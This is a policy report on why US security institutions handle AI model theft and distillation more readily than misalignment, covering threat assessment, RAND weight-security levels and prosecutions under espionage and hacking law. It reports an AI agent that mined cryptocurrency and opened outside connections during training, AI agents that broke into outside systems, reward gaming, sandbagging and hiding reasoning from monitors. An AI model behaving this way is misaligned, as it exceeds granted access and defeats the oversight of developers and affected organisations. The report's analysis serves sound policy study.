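# Why espionage threats are more legible to security institutions than misalignment

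## The two threats and what legible means here

Governments face two different dangers from the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The first is that a foreign state may steal a model from the company that built it and put it to military or intelligence use. The second, which researchers call misalignment, is that a model may behave in ways its developers never intended, with no enemy involved. States have laws, agencies and budgets for catching spies, but far less for dealing with misaligned models. One explanation is that espionage is more legible to security institutions, meaning that it fits their existing categories, offices and standards of evidence. The United States is the main case because the leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are American.

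### A theft and a malfunction

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer breaks into an American AI company's network, or recruits an employee who already has access. The officer copies one very large file containing the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that shape its response to any input. A 2024 report from RAND, a US policy research institute, on protecting weights from malicious actors describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The file is worth stealing because whoever has it can run the model without putting in the money, computing time and research effort that went into developing it. Because the company still has its own copy, it may not notice the theft.

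The second case is real. A team was training ROME, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools and runs code), when Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alarms early one morning about traffic from the team's servers. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. ROME had diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in one instance, had opened a connection to an outside computer. The prompts had not asked for either action, nor did the assigned tasks require them. The team attributed the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement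 learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks.

The engineers were competent, and they first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder because those are the usual causes of firewall alarms. They found the real cause because they had the model's own logs. An investigator without those logs could have kept looking for an intruder.

Distillation, which falls between the two cases, is a way of taking a model's abilities without taking the file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The technique is old and often legitimate. According to the law and policy forum Just Security, the campaigns that came to light in February 2026 were adversarial because they used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded defences. Helen Toner (2026),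 an AI policy researcher, told senators in April that Anthropic had identified three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. How much capability the firms gained is hard to measure from outside.

The American companies classed all this as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter, but the government soon became involved. On 23 April 2026 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum that blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted the passage in June (CNAS, 2026).

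Misalignment needs no such entity. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on national security by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, describes two ways training can produce it. In the first, the system learns to get the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Human judges, watching through a camera, trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp. In the second, the reward is sound but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. An agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course learned to go right, and it kept going right when the experimenters moved the coin.

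Ordinary unreliability usually shrinks as a system improves. Misalignment may not, since a more capable system can pursue the wrong objective more effectively. Misalignment can also stay hidden in testing as long as the wrong objective and the right one lead to the same behaviour, as they did while the coin stayed in the same place. The distinction between misalignment and hostile interference is not always clear. CNAS notes that a model that an adversary has tampered with may act much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools help detect both.

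Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models defines it more broadly, as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Misalignment is only one route to loss of control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues in response to a literature that often conflates the two. People might also hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back. ROME's behaviour was misaligned, but its developers traced it and built new training data to discourage it, so they had not lost control in either sense.

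Security institutions are the agencies responsible for intelligence, counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies), defence and cybersecurity, and the legislative committees that fund and oversee them. In the United States they include the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. All three have warned about distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is a borderline case because it does national security work but belongs to the Commerce Department.

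The field's vocabulary already favours threats from adversaries. Experts consulted for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from external threats such as hacking, but they disagreed about what AI safety means. Some confined it to reliable performance, while others included bias and deepfakes. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the new mission covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as cyberattacks and fraud, and left out systems that fail on their own. The Center compared this to worrying only about the pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. It made this criticism in the week of the renaming, so the criticism applies to the institute's stated mission, not its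 later work.

### Two meanings of "legible"

The idea of legibility comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that a central problem for any government is to know what it governs. Early modern officials had only a vague idea of who lived where, who owned which field and what the field yielded. Local people knew, but their knowledge was of little use to a stranger. Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. These names work for locals, but an ambulance dispatcher needs an unambiguous name such as "Route 77".

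Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony simplified forests in a similar way. The crown wanted revenue, so foresters recorded each forest as the volume of timber it could yield in a year. They sorted trees into size classes, counted a representative section and calculated the rest. Their tables left out fodder, medicinal bark, wild animals and the villagers' many uses of the woods. Scott likens such simplifications to abridged maps that show only what interests the official. He also thinks officials have little choice, because nobody can administer a country using unlimited detail. But an administration then acts on what its categories allow it to record, and officials are unlikely to treat something as a fact if no standard document captures it.

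Categories can leave out something vital. The foresters went on to plant single-species forests in straight rows, which gave good yields for nearly a century and then declined, because the soil had depended on the undergrowth and litter that the planners had cleared away. Categories can also change, so a government can learn to see a danger it could not see before. Scott credits the US Centers for Disease Control with discovering Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through its network of sample hospitals.

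However, learning to detect misalignment also causes problems. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, and peasants responded by building houses with as few as possible. CNAS worries about a similar response in AI. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes find an intention to deceive in that reasoning. If government buyers penalise models for such passages, developers may train models to stop writing them but leave the underlying problem unfixed.

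Scott wrote about land, forests and populations, and applying his idea to threats extends it only slightly. An agency deciding what to investigate or fund also works from forms and categories, and a danger that fits none of them is hard to count or assign to anyone.

People who work on AI safety may know the word "legible" from *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, published in November 2025. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow a model's release while it remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or commonly overlooked. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, because it removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Several readers doubted that leaders would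 delay a release over a legible problem. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler".

Dai is concerned with whether a person in charge can understand a problem, and Scott with whether an organisation can process it. A problem can be legible in one sense and not the other. A senator can easily understand the idea of a machine that disobeys, since films have told that story for decades, but may still find no statute or budget line that covers it. Distillation is nearly the reverse. Few officials could explain the technique, but they already have a category for Chinese firms taking American technology. Some entries in Dai's later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, are probably illegible in both senses, such as the need for AI systems that are competent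 at philosophy. From here on, this report uses "legibility" in Scott's sense, and "the legibility gap" means the difference in legibility between espionage and misalignment.

### Five questions

Even in Scott's sense, the idea is too vague to test until we specify what an agency needs before it can act on a danger. Five questions cover most of those needs.

1. Is there a named actor? Officials want a state, a company or a person to whom they can attribute the act.
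2. Is there a legal category? A statute or regulation has to describe the conduct, so that investigators have powers and courts have something to judge.
3. Is there an office with money? Some body must have the mandate, the staff and the budget, and must answer for failure. Such a body is the risk's institutional owner.
4. Is there political agreement? Legislators of both parties must be willing to spend money and pass laws on the matter.
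5. Is there accepted evidence? The proof has to meet a standard that officials already use.

A threat can be clear on one of these questions and unclear on another. Distillation has named actors, but the companies themselves classed it as a breach of contract, which is not itself a crime. Weight theft is a more familiar kind of threat. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an article for security professionals, treats the theft of unreleased models as the real risk to American interests and names China as the beneficiary. In the ROME case, the developers could identify exactly which system had misbehaved, but a government cannot expel, sanction or indict a model.

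Limited evidence is a problem for the whole field. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The dilemma is sharper for misalignment because nobody has yet seen its worst forms.

### The argument, in a modest and a strong version

With these questions the argument about espionage and misalignment runs as follows.

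1. Security institutions act most readily on dangers for which the answer to the five questions is yes.
2. For espionage against AI developers, the answers are mostly yes.
3. For misalignment, they are mostly no.
4. Security agendas have limited room, because staff, money and legislators' time are scarce.
5. Espionage therefore takes room that misalignment would otherwise have received.

The last step claims that espionage crowds out misalignment, and it needs more support than the earlier steps. Someone could accept that misalignment is hard for agencies to handle and still deny that espionage displaces it. Misalignment might have received little attention anyway, or the two might compete less than they seem to. CNAS points out that whether a model could copy itself to outside computers depends partly on the defences around it, and some of the defences that stop thieves may also stop a model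 from copying itself out.

The modest claim is that the legibility gap contributes to the imbalance. If it were easier to record and prosecute misalignment and to fund work against it, security institutions would give it more attention than they do now, though perhaps not as much as they give espionage. The strong claim is that the gap alone explains the imbalance. If that is right, a statute, an office and a standard of proof for misalignment should be enough to remove the imbalance.

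The strong claim has to rule out explanations in which officials see the danger but put something else first. One of Dai's readers argued that alignment is already legible and that elites ignore it because of power, economic interest and the arms race. The US Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, gives that view some support. It mentions alignment by name and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whoever drafted that sentence recognized alignment as a problem and ranked it below speed. Agents broke into real systems in 2026. An official who had only lacked a way to record the danger should have begun to act after that, but one who ranked speed first might not change course.

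## Threat assessment starts from an adversary

Security agencies look for a named actor because their usual definition of a threat requires one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022) describes an adversarial threat as "intent and capability". The 2010 risk lexicon of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses the same two criteria, so a group that wants to attack but lacks the means is an adversary but not yet a threat. Cybersecurity teams often add opportunity, meaning access to the target and a moment when an attack could work. *Intelligence led risk*, a paper on cyber defence, recommends assessing all three because cyberattacks, unlike other risks, stem from human actions.

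Officials rank countries in these terms. In *An excerpt from the Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2015), James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, placed Russia and China first among state intelligence threats because of their capabilities, their intent and the breadth of their operations.

### From threat to risk

Threat is one of three components of risk. The others are vulnerability, or how open a target is to harm, and consequence. For deliberate attacks, analysts commonly measure vulnerability as the chance that an attempt would succeed, according to a DHS definition reprinted in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*. Consequence is the effect of the event, which DHS sorts into human, economic, psychological and mission-related harm. An analyst who wants a single number can multiply:

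expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × loss if it succeeds

Suppose a foreign service has a one in five chance of trying to steal a certain model this year, half of such attempts would succeed, and a success would cost the country $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion for the year. All three inputs are guesses, but an analyst can base the first on what that service has tried before.

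Some official definitions of a threat don't require an adversary. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, teaches a broader definition from the same DHS lexicon, in which a threat can be a natural occurrence as well as a person or an action. DHS also uses the term "accidental hazard" for harm that comes from negligence, error or unintended failure, and gives the example of a chemical tank with no concrete barrier around it. The homeland security vocabulary therefore already includes a term that fits a misaligned model fairly well.

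Counterintelligence is stricter about who counts as an adversary. In *Threat Assessments to Disrupt & Defeat the Adversary*, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the part of ODNI that leads the field, describes understanding "foreign intelligence entities" as the foundation of all counterintelligence work. Such an entity can be a state, a company, a terrorist group or a single person, but it must be foreign and carry out intelligence activities. A model that an American company trained in America, and that misbehaves for reasons of its own, meets neither condition.

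### A theft and a misaligned model in the same procedure

NCSC's *Enterprise Risk Mitigation Blueprint for Non-Intelligence Agencies* (2023) sets out a sample procedure. The agency lists its critical assets, looks for its weaknesses, obtains a threat assessment, combines these into a risk assessment, writes a plan for each asset and ranks the assets by priority. A few specialised bodies, such as the FBI, supply the threat assessments, which mainly cover the interests and capabilities of foreign intelligence entities but may also cover criminals.

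An AI company worried about theft can follow this procedure fairly easily. Its critical asset is the file of model weights. The most likely thief is easy to name, since NCSC regards China as the country of greatest concern for technology theft. China's motive is not hard to infer, because American intelligence believes that it aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and a stolen model would help. A national ambition does not prove that any particular intelligence service has orders to steal any particular model, but analysts routinely work with gaps of this kind.

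The likely methods are also on record: cyber espionage, researchers placed inside American institutions, front companies and investments. The company then checks where it is exposed, such as spare copies of the weights, staff with more access than they need, or a careless supplier. It can secure the weights and vet the staff. The government can go further and use offensive counterintelligence to deceive, exploit and disrupt the foreign intelligence service.

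Advocates outside government follow the same template. Yusuf Mahmood's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026) starts from a named adversary with a stated ambition, lists that adversary's methods, including distillation and direct theft, and concludes that the government "must go on offense".

A misaligned model is hard to assess this way, first because its intent is unclear. The developers did not intend the behaviour, so their plans do not explain it. The model may have something like an aim of its own, but testers have to infer it from behaviour, and good behaviour in a test can hide a wrong aim, as in the coin experiment. Assessors also have little track record to work from. A foreign service keeps its habits for decades, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and nobody knows how well one model's record predicts the next model's behaviour.

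Capability is easier to assess, and in one respect easier for a model than for a spy, because a foreign service hides what it can do while a developer can test its own model. The model could deliberately underperform on the test, however, which is one reason misalignment worries people. Opportunity is easier still, because the developer decides which tools, networks and passwords the model gets. The agent ROME was able to mine cryptocurrency because it could run code on valuable processors.

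Deterrence mostly fails against misaligned models. DHS defines a deterrent as something that discourages an adversary by instilling "fear, doubt, or anxiety", either through the prospect of punishment or by making success look unlikely. Nobody has shown that the threat of prison or sanctions would deter a model. Fines and lawsuits could deter the developer from being careless, but that policy would target the developer, not the model. Unlike a counterintelligence officer dealing with a foreign spy, however, the developer can retrain the offender, and ROME's developers did roughly that.

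The DHS categories also make it hard to classify a risk that adapts without human intent. The lexicon calls a risk "adaptive" when humans cause it intentionally, and treats it separately because people, unlike storms, change their behaviour in response to defences. A misaligned model begins as an unintended failure, like the chemical tank, but a capable one might find its way around a barrier as a person would. Assessors who class it as an accident will tend to underrate this ability, but to class it as an adversary they have to attribute intent to it.

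Assessments of vulnerability and consequence apply to misalignment with little change. An engineer can check the network against a model that tries to copy itself out much as they would check it against a thief. The consequences are also of familiar kinds, from ROME's diverted processors to damage on a national scale.

The formula is then missing its threat term. If experts put the yearly chance of a serious attempt by the model anywhere between one in five and one in 10,000, the earlier figures for vulnerability and loss give an expected loss of between $1 billion and $500,000. That range is too wide to be much help in setting a budget. An assessor could drop the threat term and rank dangers by vulnerability and consequence alone, as CARVER, an established method for prioritising attack scenarios, does. But CARVER tends to overstate attacks that no capable adversary is likely to make. A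 sceptical official can similarly object that the enormous harm from loss of control does not show how likely it is.

### How RAND turned the worry into a specification

RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights shows how an organisation benefits from having an attacker to reason about. The study sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. The middle class includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the top class consists of highly resourced state operations. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

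RAND then listed 38 ways to obtain the weights, in nine groups. Some are routine, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, an armed break-in or a military takeover. The list also includes distillation. RAND generally required evidence that a method had been used, but it also included some that experts thought likely to emerge or knew of from unpublished cases.

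The team next scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. The scores rest on the judgement of experts drawn from 32 interviewees, who included government security specialists, AI company staff and two authorities on insider threats. The scores largely determined the security level assigned to each defence. A measure that blocks a method belongs at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight methods were infeasible for the bottom three classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the top two, so a company needs the matching defences only if it wants to withstand states or similarly capable attackers.

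The result is five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. A finance department can't budget for the worry that China might steal a model, but it can price the measures needed to reach level four by next summer. An auditor can later check whether each measure is in place, and a legislator could write the same target into a bill or a contract.

The specification looks more certain than the knowledge behind it. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about the strongest ones, and several national security specialists told the researchers that most of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. The levels are therefore least certain for attacks by foreign intelligence services. An auditor can confirm that a company has bought everything on the list for level five without knowing whether a determined state would still get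 through, but governments and companies buy security on these terms anyway.

RAND has since extended the method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies it to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These are harder to guard than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The report identifies 44 routes of attack and again defines five levels of protection. The third requires an insider-threat programme, formal classification of data and divided networks. The top two require measures such as shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which may be impossible without help from the state. The report describes what a given level of protection against a given adversary would probably require, but leaves companies to choose the level.

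A similar ladder for misalignment could rank levels of model capability, since it could not rank classes of attacker. RAND points to the frameworks in which AI developers match a model's capabilities and risks to a set of safety requirements. Some requirements for containing a misaligned model, such as restrictions on outgoing traffic, would be as easy to audit as anything in the RAND studies. The ladder would be weaker on misalignment itself, because auditors have no accepted test for whether a model has the right objective.

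### What the official assessments contain

Only one of the two main American public documents focuses on the theft of AI and leaves out loss of control. Both would do so if agencies noticed only adversaries.

NCSC's *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) fits this pattern closely. The sixth of its nine goals is to protect critical technology, explicitly including AI, from foreign intelligence entities and insiders. The strategy also describes AI as a tool that foreign services use for espionage and influence, and that American officers should use against them. It doesn't mention a model escaping its developers' control, and it could hardly do so under NCSC's definition of counterintelligence, which covers only activities by or for foreign governments, organisations and persons, or international terrorists. The strategy was meant to last three years, and NCSC still featured it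 on its website in September 2026. The White House (2026) similarly listed protection from "foreign theft, diversion, and exploitation" among the four main aims of its August 2026 strategy for national security science and technology.

Surprisingly, the AI section of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026, does not mention theft. It attributes China's progress to a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and partnerships abroad. But it does say it is essential that humans keep control of the machines, and it warns that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risk of autonomy before wide deployment.

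Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence and the country's most senior intelligence official, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) spoke of machines that may "threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is close to a description of misalignment.

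American intelligence has warned about human control of AI, but in a different form from its warnings about other threats. ODNI estimates that the number of missiles able to threaten the American homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and it judges that foreign hackers will "almost certainly" continue their operations. It offers no estimate, incident or degree of confidence on human control of AI. Gabbard repeatedly introduced judgements with "the IC assesses", meaning the intelligence community, but she described human control of AI as something it would be "critical to ensure". That is advice about what people should do, which an agency cannot easily track from one year to the next.

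The scope of the warning is also unclear. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) interpreted the passage on autonomy as being about warfare, which fits its position after a discussion of targeting and uncrewed vehicles, but Gabbard's phrase "across all domains" is broader. Defense One also observed that the assessment treats AI mostly as a force that shapes other threats, such as China or terrorism, and less as a threat in its own right. In addition, ODNI focuses on the most serious threats of the coming year, while many people who worry about loss of control expect the worst of it later.

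The absence of AI theft from that section probably does little harm to counterintelligence, because theft can be covered elsewhere. NCSC also produces a national assessment that ranks foreign intelligence threats and helps officials decide where to put resources. Misalignment can't appear in that ranking because it is, by definition, not a foreign intelligence threat.

Even so, a named adversary does not guarantee action. Testifying to the House Intelligence Committee on AI and counterintelligence, David Feith said Washington had recognised Chinese technology theft for more than a decade but had changed far too little. He complained that much of the China challenge had produced "Sputnik warnings without a Sputnik response", referring to how the United States reorganised its science and defence after the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

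### Why intended harm is easier to blame

Agencies may have inherited part of this preference from politics. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that a bad situation becomes a political problem when people can tell a story in which someone's action caused it. She sorted these stories by whether the action was purposeful and whether its result was intended. Blame is easiest to assign when both are true, as in an assault or a conspiracy. People speak of accident or fate when neither is true, and Stone put machines that run amok in this group along with storms and earthquakes. Her two intermediate groups are purposeful acts with unintended results, such as carelessness or an unforeseen side effect, and intended results brought about through an intermediary.

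The theft of a model is plainly a story of intent. The cause of misalignment is open to dispute, and Stone's main point was that political actors fight over which story prevails. A developer will prefer to call it an accident, while a critic will say that the company was careless, or that it knew the risk and went ahead. The Pentagon's decision to rank speed above alignment would help a critic make that case. On Stone's account, misalignment can become a political problem without a foreign enemy, but it needs someone to hold responsible, and that could be a developer.

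Psychologists have found a related bias in individuals. In one experiment in Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske's *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made an honest mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the staff work harder. The loss was identical, but participants who read the deliberate version thought it did the employees more harm.

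In another experiment, participants read about a town that had run short of water, saw a list of the resulting losses and estimated the total, which was roughly $2,900. Those who believed the harm was unintended guessed about $2,800 on average, while those who believed a man had caused it deliberately guessed about $5,100. People still inflated intended harm when they were paid for accuracy, and a desire to blame someone appeared to explain this. Ames and Fiske warned that societies with limited resources may neglect unintended harms that are just as damaging.

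These findings apply better to voters than to agencies. The participants were lay people reading short stories, with no training, no colleagues to correct them and nothing at stake beyond a small payment. An analyst who follows the DHS method estimates consequence separately from threat, which should guard against inflating a loss because it was intended. Legislators have less protection, since they answer to people much like the participants. The experiments compared intended with unintended harm, but none involved an AI model, and a reader who believes a model "wanted" to cause damage might react as if a person had done it.

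Counterintelligence would produce the imbalance even without a psychological bias, because its rules require a foreign actor at the outset. An officer who weighed intended and unintended harm equally would still have to send a misaligned model to another office. Finding out whether security professionals share the lay bias would take an experiment on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) comes from a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts about when they expect advanced AI to arrive and how probable they think loss of control is, not about how they weigh intended and unintended harm.

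## Criminal law, clearances and insider rules assume a human culprit

An agency that has identified a threat needs legal authority to deal with it. Under American law, prosecutors can charge someone who steals AI technology, and long before that an agency can refuse a doubtful applicant access to its secrets. But these powers depend on what a person knew, intended or did in the past, and it is unclear how far any of that applies to a misaligned model.

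### A crime defined by its foreign beneficiary

The most serious charge for stealing technology on another country's behalf is economic espionage, which Congress created in 1996 as section 1831 of Title 18 of the US Code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1124. Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831* lists four things that prosecutors must prove:

1. The defendant stole information, or obtained, destroyed or conveyed it without the owner's permission.
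2. The defendant knew that the information was proprietary.
3. The information was in fact a trade secret.
4. The defendant knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which is roughly an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns or controls.

A companion offence, theft of trade secrets, does not require any link to a foreign government. It carries up to 10 years in prison per count, compared with 15 for economic espionage.

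These elements fit the theft of a model fairly well. *Economic espionage* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021), the text of the statute, covers unauthorised copying, downloading and uploading, so a thief cannot argue that the company still has its own copy. Model weights would probably count as a trade secret if the developer had kept them secret. Distillation is a harder case. The statute also covers obtaining a trade secret by deception, and the distillation campaigns of early 2026 used fraudulent accounts, but prosecutors would have to persuade a court that answers a company sells to the public contain its secrets.

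The Justice Department has prosecuted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centres, under section 1831. Ding took information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, but not model weights. From the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Within a year he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that a young Chinese technology company was courting him when the thefts began, and that he planned for his own company, Zhisuan Technology, to succeed by working with the Chinese government.

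A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft. Prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025, and it went to trial with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each per category of trade secret. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused because he found no such requirement in the statute, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026.

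On 20 August, seven months after Ding's conviction, Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria's main doubt concerned timing. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023, but he had finished uploading the files that April. Prosecutors answered that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022, and that his download of the files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria called the inference about Ding's earlier intent a "real stretch" and said the government had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized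 and feeble".

Ding's sentence was light. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding received a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

A threat can therefore fit a statute well and still be hard to prosecute. Evidence pointing to Chinese companies was not enough to sustain the espionage convictions of a former Google engineer, because a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A prosecution can also fail when the defendant belongs to the state. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise,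 according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

When the charge that best fitted its account of the case failed, the government could still use a lesser offence and foreign policy against Ding. The theft charges required no link to a state, and they stood. In October the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities in his business network (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are an administrative measure, so officials did not have to convince a jury.

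### Hacking law requires someone who knew

A misaligned model is most likely to raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. In 2026, AI agents that several American developers were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges.

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, an article on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) explains why the developers might not be criminally liable. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant entered a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access allowed. Under Justice Department policy, they must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is close to the usual meaning of "knowingly" in criminal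 law. As Just Security explains, defendants must be aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, but need not know that they are breaking the law. No human at the companies had told the agents to break into anything.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy may be attempting one anyway. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports that they have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators".

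Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would make them read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

Ohm's comparison makes it easy to see how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds a person who knew what he was doing, which a prosecutor would otherwise lack. American courts can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and they can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. They have no settled way of doing this with a model, so when an agent carries out the same break-in, it is not clear whose knowledge the prosecutor would prove.

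Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, suggested a way round this to Johnson. He argued that the first company whose agent hacked somebody could say it did not know this was possible, but after a second, third or fourth incident no company could say so, and the next hack would be at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument would make it harder for a company to claim it was surprised, but it may not be enough under the CFAA. A developer can know that its agents sometimes break into other people's systems without knowing that one is doing so now. Criminal lawyers would usually call that recklessness, a lesser form of fault than knowledge. The Ding ruling shows how much timing can matter, since Chhabria would not infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that autumn. Kajunju's argument would be stronger against a company whose staff watched an intrusion in progress and let it continue.

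Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offered the Associated Press a different comparison. Someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone. Nelson was not sure that the models deserved the comparison. The comparison is also closer to negligence law, which mostly supports lawsuits for damages, than to hacking law. Tucker (2026), who quotes Nelson in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, adds that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, because the models acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack.

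The main appellate decision so far on AI agents and the CFAA arose from a dispute over online shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its users. At customers' request, the assistant entered their password-protected Amazon accounts without identifying itself to Amazon as an AI agent, and Amazon sued. A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, though she thought it a close question. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court read the Act as covering access by a person, not a tool. The court held that the customer was the person using the assistant, so Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers.

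The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution. But the judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

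It is unclear how the ruling would apply to a developer's own tests. If access is attributed to whoever uses the tool, a company that runs its own agent in its own laboratory looks like the user, which would help a prosecutor. The prosecutor would still have to show that someone at the company knew about the break-in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert published the day before the ruling, also treated the companies' exposure under the Act as an open question.

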